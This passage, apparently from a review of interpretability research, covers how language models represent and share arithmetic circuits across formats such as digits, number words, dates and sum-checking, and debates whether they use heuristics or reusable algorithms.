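They rescaled this preference to a number M, which is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the flipped one. They then estimated how far M would move if they copied one MLP neuron's activity from the original prompt into the flipped one:

score = [a(original) − a(flipped)] × (slope of M with respect to a)

where a is the neuron's activity at the last token of the prompt. This shortcut, called attribution patching, gives an estimate for every neuron at once, whereas ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for each. The researchers averaged the scores over all the problems in a format and took the top 1% of neurons as the circuit for that format.

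The scores were based on the models' own answers because the models are usually wrong in Spanish and Italian. Scores based on the correct answers would have picked out neurons that could produce the right answer, even if the models relied on other neurons. But comparing plus prompts with minus prompts can also pick out neurons that respond only to the sign in the prompt, so the circuit may include neurons that do no adding.

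### How much the circuits share

Like the 54% overlap between arithmetic operators in Llama3-8B, the Jaccard score counts the neurons in both circuits as a share of those in either, so it can make the overlap look smaller than it is. If two circuits have 100 neurons each and share 25, the score is 25/175, or about 0.14. For circuits of equal size with a score of J, the fraction of each circuit that also belongs to the other is

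shared fraction = 2J / (1 + J)

This conversion gives the percentages in the last column of the table, which are approximate because the published scores are averages over the 13 models and the conversion is not linear. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would share about 1% of their members, so even the Italian circuits overlap with the digit circuits far more than they would by chance. Still, about three-quarters of the English circuit and nearly seven-eighths of the Italian one lie outside the digit circuit.

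These figures are consistent with the finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for both plain sums and dates. The top 1% of that model's MLP neurons is about 4,500 neurons across 32 layers, so all 28 could belong to both the digit circuit and the English circuit and still make up less than 1% of each.

Some of the difference between formats probably has little to do with adding. De Varda and colleagues measured neurons at the point where the model begins its answer, so neurons that prepare the first word or digit of the answer would also score well. The neurons that prepare a word may differ from those that prepare a digit.

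### Which problems the models get right

In every model, English had the largest overlap with digits and the highest accuracy of the three languages. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant. The sample is small, and some of the models are different sizes of the same model, so overlap and accuracy might both simply rise with size.

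The researchers also compared individual problems within each model, which removes that concern. For each verbal problem, they added up the scores of the digit circuit's neurons to measure how much the model was using that circuit. This measure correlated significantly with success in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between right and wrong answers.

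De Varda and colleagues can predict failure on a verbal problem more confidently than success from how much a model uses its digit circuit. When a model hardly used the circuit, it almost always got the problem wrong. It was more likely to be right when it used the circuit heavily, but it might still fail for another reason.

They checked the result by ordinary activation patching. At the last token of the flipped prompt, they replaced the digit circuit's activity with its activity on the original prompt and measured how much of the preference for the original answer returned. In 35 of the 38 combinations of model and language, more of it returned on problems the model normally solved than on problems it normally got wrong, and this relationship was significant in 32. The relationship was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers. The digit circuit therefore affects the answers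 to verbal problems, most strongly when the model succeeds.

Entropy, which is high when the model spreads its prediction over many possible next tokens, can also predict whether an answer will be correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, use of the circuit accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English and 5.3% in Spanish, while entropy accounted for 11.9% in English and 20.4% in Spanish. The circuit measure did at least as well as two probes that the researchers had trained on digit problems to predict correctness, and it still added information after they controlled for all the other measures.

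### Separate circuits or one circuit that fails

Models get over 90% of the Italian problems wrong, so an average over all the problems mostly describes failed attempts. The low overlap could mean that models use different neurons to add in Italian, but it could also mean that they fail to understand the number words. A model that can't work out which number "quarantaquattro" stands for has nothing to pass to its addition neurons. Those neurons would then respond much the same way to the plus and minus versions of a problem, and the method would leave them out. In that case, the model has no separate addition circuit for Italian and fails before it reaches the one it shares with digits.

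A further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B partly supports this explanation. De Varda and colleagues drew new sets of problems so that the model answered 80% correctly in each format. The circuit for each format predicted success in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53, so the digit circuit is not special in this respect. But the highest correlations were between two verbal formats, and circuits from verbal problems predicted success on digit problems less well, at 0.26 to 0.28. Some of the neurons may therefore be specific to number words, perhaps because they help the model read or write those words.

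Naganna and colleagues found much more complete sharing between plain arithmetic, code and word problems, and the models reached the answer at the same depth in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, a probe first recovered more than half of the answers at layer 19 in each format. The contrast with de Varda and colleagues arises partly because Naganna and colleagues looked for the neurons only on problems that the models solved, and partly because they chose models that read each number up to 999 as one token, so the models did not have to assemble a number from several words.

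Even there, the overlap between the three formats was highest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer and fell as the researchers included more. This suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons, and that the other neurons involved depend on the format. Lan and colleagues found a similar mixture in GPT-2 Small when it continues sequences, with some attention heads used for numerals, number words and months, and others that matter for only some of them.

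*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model's internal vectors for sums written in digits with its vectors for the same sums in English words, such as "five plus three". The vectors were clearly more similar than a baseline in the early and middle layers, but the similarity gradually fell to nearly zero. This is consistent with the two sets of vectors converging in the middle of the network and diverging again as the model prepares its output.

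Similar vectors don't guarantee that the same neurons can process both formats. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of models that take in more than text, distinguishes between two formats that represent numbers along the same directions and two that arrange numbers the same way but along different directions. This matters for reuse because a neuron responds to fixed directions. If "44" and "forty-four" were at matching points on two different circles, a neuron tuned to one circle might not respond to the other.

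De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what the shared neurons compute, and the neurons may compute different things in the two formats. They also did not copy activity from a digit problem into a verbal one, so the study provides evidence of shared neurons with shared effects, but not of transfer.

### Checking a sum that is already written

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that can add 5 and 8 also notices that "5 + 8 = 16" is wrong. They used four small models trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained a short word problem and a solution such as "Jane has 5 + 8 = 13 apples. So, she has 13 apples in total." The model had to judge whether the solution was valid. The operands had one digit each, and all the sums were between 10 and 19.

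The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, in the final statement, or in both. They gave credit only when the model rejected the flawed solution and also accepted the correct version of it:

| Model | 16 in the sum, 13 in the final statement | 16 in both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 41% |

All four models answered correctly every time they had to complete the equations themselves. They therefore had a working addition circuit but made little use of it when they checked a sum. They mostly detected mismatches between two written numbers, and they usually missed the error when both numbers were wrong in the same way.

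Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to attention heads they call consistency heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 2 in layer 12 links a digit in the final statement to the corresponding digit in the sum when the two match. If one place has "16" and the other has "13", the head links the 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If both have "16", it links both pairs of digits, as it does in a correct solution.

To test whether these heads control the judgement, the researchers gave the model a solution with 16 in both places. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from a solution in which the numbers disagreed. The model became much better at rejecting the faulty solutions, and similar changes worked in the other three models. However, the researchers multiplied the new patterns by more than 3, so the experiment shows what the heads can do at above-normal strength.

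### Why the sum may arrive too late

The proposed explanation is that the consistency heads compare the written numbers before the model has finished its own calculation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, these heads are in layers 12 and 13 of 28, but probes could recover the correct sum only in later layers.

If this is right, making the sum available in an earlier layer should help. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, so at the 1 in "5 + 8 = 16" it predicts the next digit, and its upper layers contain information about the correct one, 3. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the layer 22 vector from the 1 to layer 1 at the next token, the incorrect 6. Accuracy on solutions with the same error in both places rose by around 81 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall much on solutions with an error only in the sum, so the added vector did not simply make the model reject more often.

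Similar interventions greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini but helped Llama-3.2-3B only modestly. Phi-3-Mini was the only model whose middle layers already contained substantial information about the correct sum, and it was also the best at spotting these errors without intervention. The layer-order account predicts this, but a single model is weak evidence, and Phi-3-Mini still missed most of the errors.

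The order of the layers explains why the existing consistency heads miss the error, but not why training didn't produce later heads that would catch it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has several layers after layer 22, and an attention head in one of them could in principle attend to the equation and compare the computed sum with the written one. The explanation also only covers judgements that the model gives immediately. If a model first writes out its own calculation, the result becomes part of the text, and even the earliest layers can use it at the following tokens.

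*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studied a model that had learned to solve puzzles by writing out its reasoning. Each prompt stated a target number, so the number needed for checking was in the text from the start. When the model reached a correct answer, 33 of its 576 attention heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target in the prompt. Disabling such heads could stop the model from verifying its answer. This model also checks by comparing numbers, but for these puzzles that is the right test.

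Other experiments have found correct information inside models that give wrong answers. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) applied simple probes to models' internal activity during additions of three-digit numbers. The probes could recover both the answer a model was going to give and the correct one, even when the two differed. The paper's error detectors predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the model would be right. Probes trained on plain sums also worked on additions within longer written solutions, which suggests that the representations carry over to that setting.

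A similar gap appears when models compare numbers in different notations, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes recovered the right choice in 93.5 to 98.9% of cases, but the models chose correctly in only 50 to 70%. They made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, so they were hardly using the values.

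Ordinary and scientific notation share a code for size only in a limited sense. In Mistral-7B, one linear probe trained on both notations recovered the logarithms of the numbers almost perfectly, but a probe trained on only one notation did much worse on the other. Further training on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so the gap is not a fixed limit of these models. Accuracy reached 95% when the training also rewarded internal activity from which a probe could read the comparison.

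### Longer numbers

Sharing can also fail within ordinary addition in digits. A person who adds on paper uses the same procedure for four-digit and eight-digit numbers. In the workshop paper *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) looked for this consistency in Gemma-2-2B. They varied each operand from one to eight digits, giving 64 types of sum, and used patching to find the important attention heads for each.

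The heads fell into three broad patterns. One appeared when both operands had the same number of digits, and another when one operand had a single digit. In the remaining cases, the important heads were spread through the network and included many from the other two patterns. The researchers call the changes between patterns "algorithmic phase transitions". Accuracy also changed sharply between the three groups of problems, and the model did better when the longer number came first.

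They describe the evidence as preliminary, and it has a serious gap because they patched only attention heads, assuming that heads carry out algorithms while MLPs mainly retrieve facts. The studies of neurons and helices found instead that MLPs do most of the adding and heads deliver the operands. The model could therefore be using different heads for different lengths to fetch the digits, then adding them in the same way.

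The first author's later paper includes the MLPs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats the model as a network of over 79,000 connections between attention heads and MLP layers. For each type of sum, the importance of a connection e is

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(whole model)]

where L measures the model's performance. Sun then ranked the connections by importance and calculated how well the rankings for different types of sum agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical.

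With a threshold of 0.4 for agreement, all 64 types belonged to one group, which Sun takes as a sign that some components matter for addition in general. With a threshold of 0.6, they split into about five groups:

- Both numbers have the same number of digits.
- Their lengths differ by one digit.
- The first number is longer.
- The second number is longer.
- The second number has one digit.

The number of groups depends on the threshold, but a separate way of plotting the circuits, which used no threshold, also showed distinct clusters.

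The split between a longer first number and a longer second number is surprising because a + b equals b + a. In some cases, swapping the lengths changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy declined smoothly within a group as the numbers grew longer, but it could drop steeply between groups, such as from two six-digit numbers to a six-digit number plus a seven-digit one. Sun concludes that the model does not consistently build long additions out of shorter ones.

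Sun acknowledges that different circuits can still carry out the same algorithm. Gemma reads numbers digit by digit, so the distance between the two units digits depends on the length of the second number, and the model may need different heads to bring them together. If it also has separate neurons for each decimal place, as Baeumel and colleagues found for three-digit sums, longer numbers would require more neurons even if the algorithm stayed the same. Sun's method treats each MLP layer as a whole, so it can't show whether the same neurons add the digits once the heads have brought them together.

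## Whether narrow rules and wide reuse are compatible

Llama-3.1-8B adds months and hours with neurons that it also uses for plain sums, and Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the year of a citation with a feature that helps it add 36 and 59. It is tempting to conclude that these models can't be using a bag of heuristics. Written out, the argument is:

1. In a bag of heuristics, each rule belongs to one kind of text.
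2. The parts that add numbers in plain sums also serve other kinds of text.
3. Therefore, these models do not do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics.

Nikankin and colleagues open the heuristics paper by asking whether language models use "robust reusable algorithms" or memorise parts of their training data. Because this question presents algorithms as the reusable option, readers could take evidence of reuse as evidence of an algorithm, though no one seems to have published exactly that argument.

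The conclusion follows from the two statements before it, and there is good evidence that some parts serve several kinds of text, but the claim that a heuristic belongs to only one kind is weak. Nikankin and colleagues define a heuristic by a pattern in the numbers and the answers that go with it, as in "the result is between 150 and 180", and not by the surrounding text. They tested only bare sums, so their experiments could not have shown that the rules work only there. They care about algorithms because an algorithm would work on new problems, while memorised answers suffice only for a limited set, so the reuse they have in mind seems to be on new numbers.

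### Two kinds of narrowness

Let f(a, b, c) be the activity of some part of a model when the operands are a and b and the kind of text is c. The part is narrow in numbers if, for a given c, it is active on only a few pairs (a, b). It is narrow in context if, for a given pair, it is active in only a few kinds of text. The heuristics account concerns narrowness in numbers, but the argument from reuse works only if heuristics are also narrow in context. All four combinations are possible:

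| | One kind of text | Several kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| **Few pairs of numbers** | A memorised date, such as 1995 for volume 36 of *Polymer* | Haiku's feature for 6 + 9 |
| **Most or all pairs** | A small network trained only to add and take the remainder after division by 113 | Llama's 28 addition neurons, taken together |

The feature for 6 + 9 can help with only 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but it also helps to date a journal article. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied handles all 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Its method is among the clearest examples of an algorithm that researchers have found in a transformer, yet the network was trained on only one kind of problem. So whether a mechanism is an algorithm or an entry in a lookup table does not determine whether it is reused across contexts.

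In arithmetic, how narrow a component is also depends on whether it is a single neuron or a group of neurons. Each of Llama's two neurons with a period of 2 helps determine only whether the total is odd or even, but all 28 neurons together represent nearly the whole total.

De Varda and colleagues describe a similar gap in their own results, using a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. The implementation level concerns which components a system uses, and the algorithmic level concerns the procedure they carry out. Finding that two formats use the same neurons shows a shared implementation, but it leaves open the algorithmic question of whether those neurons follow separate rules or a single method.

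### What the experiments found in common

Two contexts can share a code, meaning the model represents numbers along the same directions in both. They can share units, such as neurons, features or attention heads. They can also share a whole calculation, in which the same units turn the same kind of input into the same kind of result.

Sharing is easier to interpret if we vary the text and the task separately. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) did this with five open models, using expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3 written in digits and in English words. In one task the models had to calculate the answer, and in another they only converted the expression from one notation to the other. For each task, the researchers selected the most important 2.5% of the connections between attention heads and MLP layers. They then kept one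 task's connections intact while the model did another task, and replaced the activity on every other connection with activity from an altered prompt.

The circuits for calculating in digits and in words overlapped more than most pairs and supported a similar range of tasks. Calculating and converting used noticeably different circuits, even when the prompts contained the same expression. The type of calculation therefore seems to matter more than the notation. However, in Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for writing an expression in words could also calculate reasonably well, probably because it included 2.5% of the connections, which was more than the conversion required.

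Kisako and colleagues also warn that low overlap does not prove that two mechanisms are independent, since a few shared connections may account for much of their effect. This applies to the low overlap that de Varda and colleagues found between digits and number words. However, the connections in the newer study run between whole heads and whole MLP layers, so two tasks could use the same connections but different neurons within each layer.

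These are the main cases of sharing, with one case where models share little:

| Study | Model | What the contexts share | Contexts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Unit: a feature for 6 + 9 | Plain sums, a journal citation | Suppressing or replacing the feature |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Code, units and most of the addition step | Plain sums, months, weekdays, hours | Ablation, steering, copying activity between tasks |
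| Naganna and colleagues | Three Llama models | Units: neurons in later layers | Plain arithmetic, Python code, word problems | Ablation, copying activity between formats |
| De Varda and colleagues | 13 models | Some units: 13–25% of each circuit | Digits, number words in three languages | Overlap, patching within a format |
| Kisako and colleagues | Five models | Connections between heads and layers | Digits, English number words | Overlap, doing one task with another's circuit |
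| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Code for one operand | Addition and five other tasks | Replacing activity with a fitted helix |
| Lan and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Units: four attention heads | Sequences of numerals, number words and months | Ablation, doing one task with another's circuit |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Four small models | Little of the calculation | Completing a sum, checking a written sum | Accuracy on faulty sums, changing attention |

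Of these studies, the work on dates comes closest to showing a whole shared calculation. Even there, the model shares the addition but needs a further step to turn 14 into February.

Only Naganna and colleagues both classified neurons by the number rules they follow and tested them in several kinds of text. In Llama-3-8B, between 94% and 100% of the shared neurons for addition, subtraction and multiplication followed at least one recognisable rule in every format. The exact set of rule types was less stable, especially outside addition, where only 20 to 25% of the neurons kept the same set in all three formats. Many neurons therefore respond to narrow sets of numbers and still work in several kinds of text, though their rules may shift somewhat.

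Naganna and colleagues, who work within the heuristics account, call the shared units "arithmetic heuristic neurons" and conclude that arithmetic is "largely form-invariant at the neuron level". Kisako and colleagues also hold that the same heuristics can serve more than one notation. They found that the circuit for calculating an expression was little use for identifying which part to calculate first. One explanation they suggest is that models handle several terms at once with a bag of heuristics, instead of working through the expression step by step.

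### Why sharing saves parts

There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Suppose a model has to add last digits in 20 kinds of text. With a separate rule for each pair in each kind of text, it needs 100 × 20 = 2,000 rules. With a shared table, it needs 100 rules and, for each kind of text, a mechanism that recognises that the text requires addition and brings the right digits together. If each mechanism takes only one part, the total is 100 + 20 = 120.

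In practice, each may take many parts. With n rules, m kinds of text and k parts for each way of calling the rules, sharing is cheaper if

n + km < nm

which is the same as

k < n(m − 1)/m

With 100 rules and 20 kinds of text, sharing would save parts as long as each kind of text needed fewer than 95 parts of its own.

A shared rule also gets more training. Every plain sum that involves 6 + 9 can improve the rule that Haiku later uses in a citation, so the model doesn't have to relearn it from reference lists.

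These advantages make sharing plausible, but they don't prove it happens. Training rewards accurate predictions and doesn't directly penalize a model for using more parts. Llama-3.1-8B has about 450,000 MLP neurons, so 2,000 separate rules with one neuron each would use less than half a percent of them. The model also seems to have some duplicates or alternatives, since it can still answer many date questions without its 28 addition neurons.

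Sharing can also cause timing problems, because the model may compute a shared sum too late for some uses. This seems to happen when small models check written sums. A second copy of the rules in an earlier layer could solve the problem, but it would require more components.

The reduction in size from sharing doesn't favour an algorithm over heuristics either. If a method takes 28 neurons, separate copies for 20 kinds of text take 560. Sharing one copy and adding one part for each kind of text reduces the total to 48, or by a factor of about 12. For the table of 100 rules, the factor is about 17, so reuse makes an even larger difference when a model has many narrow rules.

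### Whether the rules are unrelated

Nikankin and colleagues also call the heuristics "unrelated" and their combination "unordered". The way the heuristics work together gives grounds to challenge these claims, but the range of text in which the model uses them does not.

Neurons in the same layer act at the same time and their outputs add up, so they have no order. Order can matter between layers, as it does in the graph of Haiku's addition.

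Whether the rules are unrelated is a harder question, because Feucht and colleagues found that the 28 neurons form six groups by period. A simplified example shows how neurons in such a group depend on one another. Suppose three neurons write to the circle with period 5, and their output vectors point to 0°, 120° and 240°. Each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between its own vector and the position of the answer. If the answer leaves remainder 1, its position is 72°, and the activities are

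cos(72° − 0°) = 0.31

cos(72° − 120°) = 0.67

cos(72° − 240°) = −0.98

When we multiply each vector by its activity and add the results, the total points to exactly 72°. None of the three vectors points there by itself. If we remove the third neuron, the total of the other two points about 20° too far round the circle.

In this example, a neuron's contribution makes sense only together with the others, whereas in a bag of independent rules, each active rule supports the answers that fit it. The real groups work on the same principle as the example, though their combined vectors point only roughly to the right position, so it is misleading to call the neurons within a group unrelated.

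The groups themselves are more independent. Feucht and colleagues report that the output vectors of different groups are at right angles, so one group can change its position without disturbing another's. Each group also contributes a fact that fits many possible totals, such as the remainder after division by 5, and only a few totals fit all the facts. This resembles a bag of heuristics in which each rule belongs to a group of neurons instead of a single neuron.

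The strongest argument against the bag-of-heuristics account comes from how Llama handles dates. On that account, many neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit their rule. Raising the score of "14" wouldn't help with "six months after August", because the model has to output "February". Yet copying activity from this question into a plain sum makes the model output 14. The neurons must therefore write the total in a form that later layers can turn into either a numeral or a month. This looks like a routine that returns a number for other parts of the model to use, and Feucht and colleagues call it a "generic addition mechanism".

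Defenders of the heuristics account can reasonably reply that it already includes indirect heuristics, several of which could build up the number 14 in the middle of the network for later layers to use. Nikankin and colleagues also allow for a circular code. They call Fourier features "only a partial view" because arithmetic also involves other features and heuristics that rely on the Fourier ones. The step from 14 to February may also consist of narrow rules.

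But the reply makes the account harder to test. If a heuristic can respond to any pattern, write any intermediate result and depend on any other heuristic, then every neural network is a bag of heuristics and no experiment could count against the idea. The account needs limits to predict anything. If each rule could serve only a few kinds of text, for example, reuse would be evidence against the account, but Nikankin and colleagues set no such limit. They do say that the rules are unrelated, and the period groups are evidence against that, at least for the 28 neurons.

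### Whether the two accounts describe the same neurons

As with GPT-J, the two accounts may describe some of the same neurons in different terms. For example, Feucht and colleagues describe Llama's neuron 10297 as having a period of 2, but under the heuristics account, it would count as a rule for odd results.

No one seems to have checked how many of the 28 neurons are among those that Nikankin and colleagues classified. The totals can't settle this. It might seem that 28 shared neurons are a small part of a bag with 200 neurons per layer, but the two studies counted different things:

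| | 28 neurons | 200 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama3-8B |
| Layers | Layer 18 only | Layer 16 to the end, 3,200 neurons in total |
| Tasks | Plain sums, months, weekdays, hours | Four operators, each with its own set |
| Operands in plain sums | 1 to 100 | 0 to 300 |
| Basis for selection | Direction of the neuron's output vector | Effect of patching the neuron on the answer |
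| Test of sufficiency | Set the rest of layer 18 to zero and leave other layers intact | Replace the rest of these layers, and other parts outside the circuit, with averages |

The difference in layers matters most. A neuron in layer 30 that turns a finished sum into the token "95" can be among the 200 for its layer but not among the 28. Even a model that added entirely by rotation would need such neurons. The selection rules can also pick different neurons within layer 18. A neuron whose output vector lies partly outside the directions for the sum may strongly affect the answer and still miss the threshold. A lower threshold would include more than 28 neurons.

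A fair comparison would use one model and one set of sums. Researchers could rank the neurons in layer 18 separately by output direction and by the effect of patching them, then make operand plots for the top neurons on either list. If nearly all the influential neurons belonged to period groups, the heuristics in that layer would be parts of a circular code. If many followed rules that don't fit the periods, such as the rule for multiples of 8 that Nikankin and colleagues found in layer 29, the circular code would explain only part of the calculation. Making the same plots for questions about months and hours would show whether each neuron keeps its rule when the text contains no sum.
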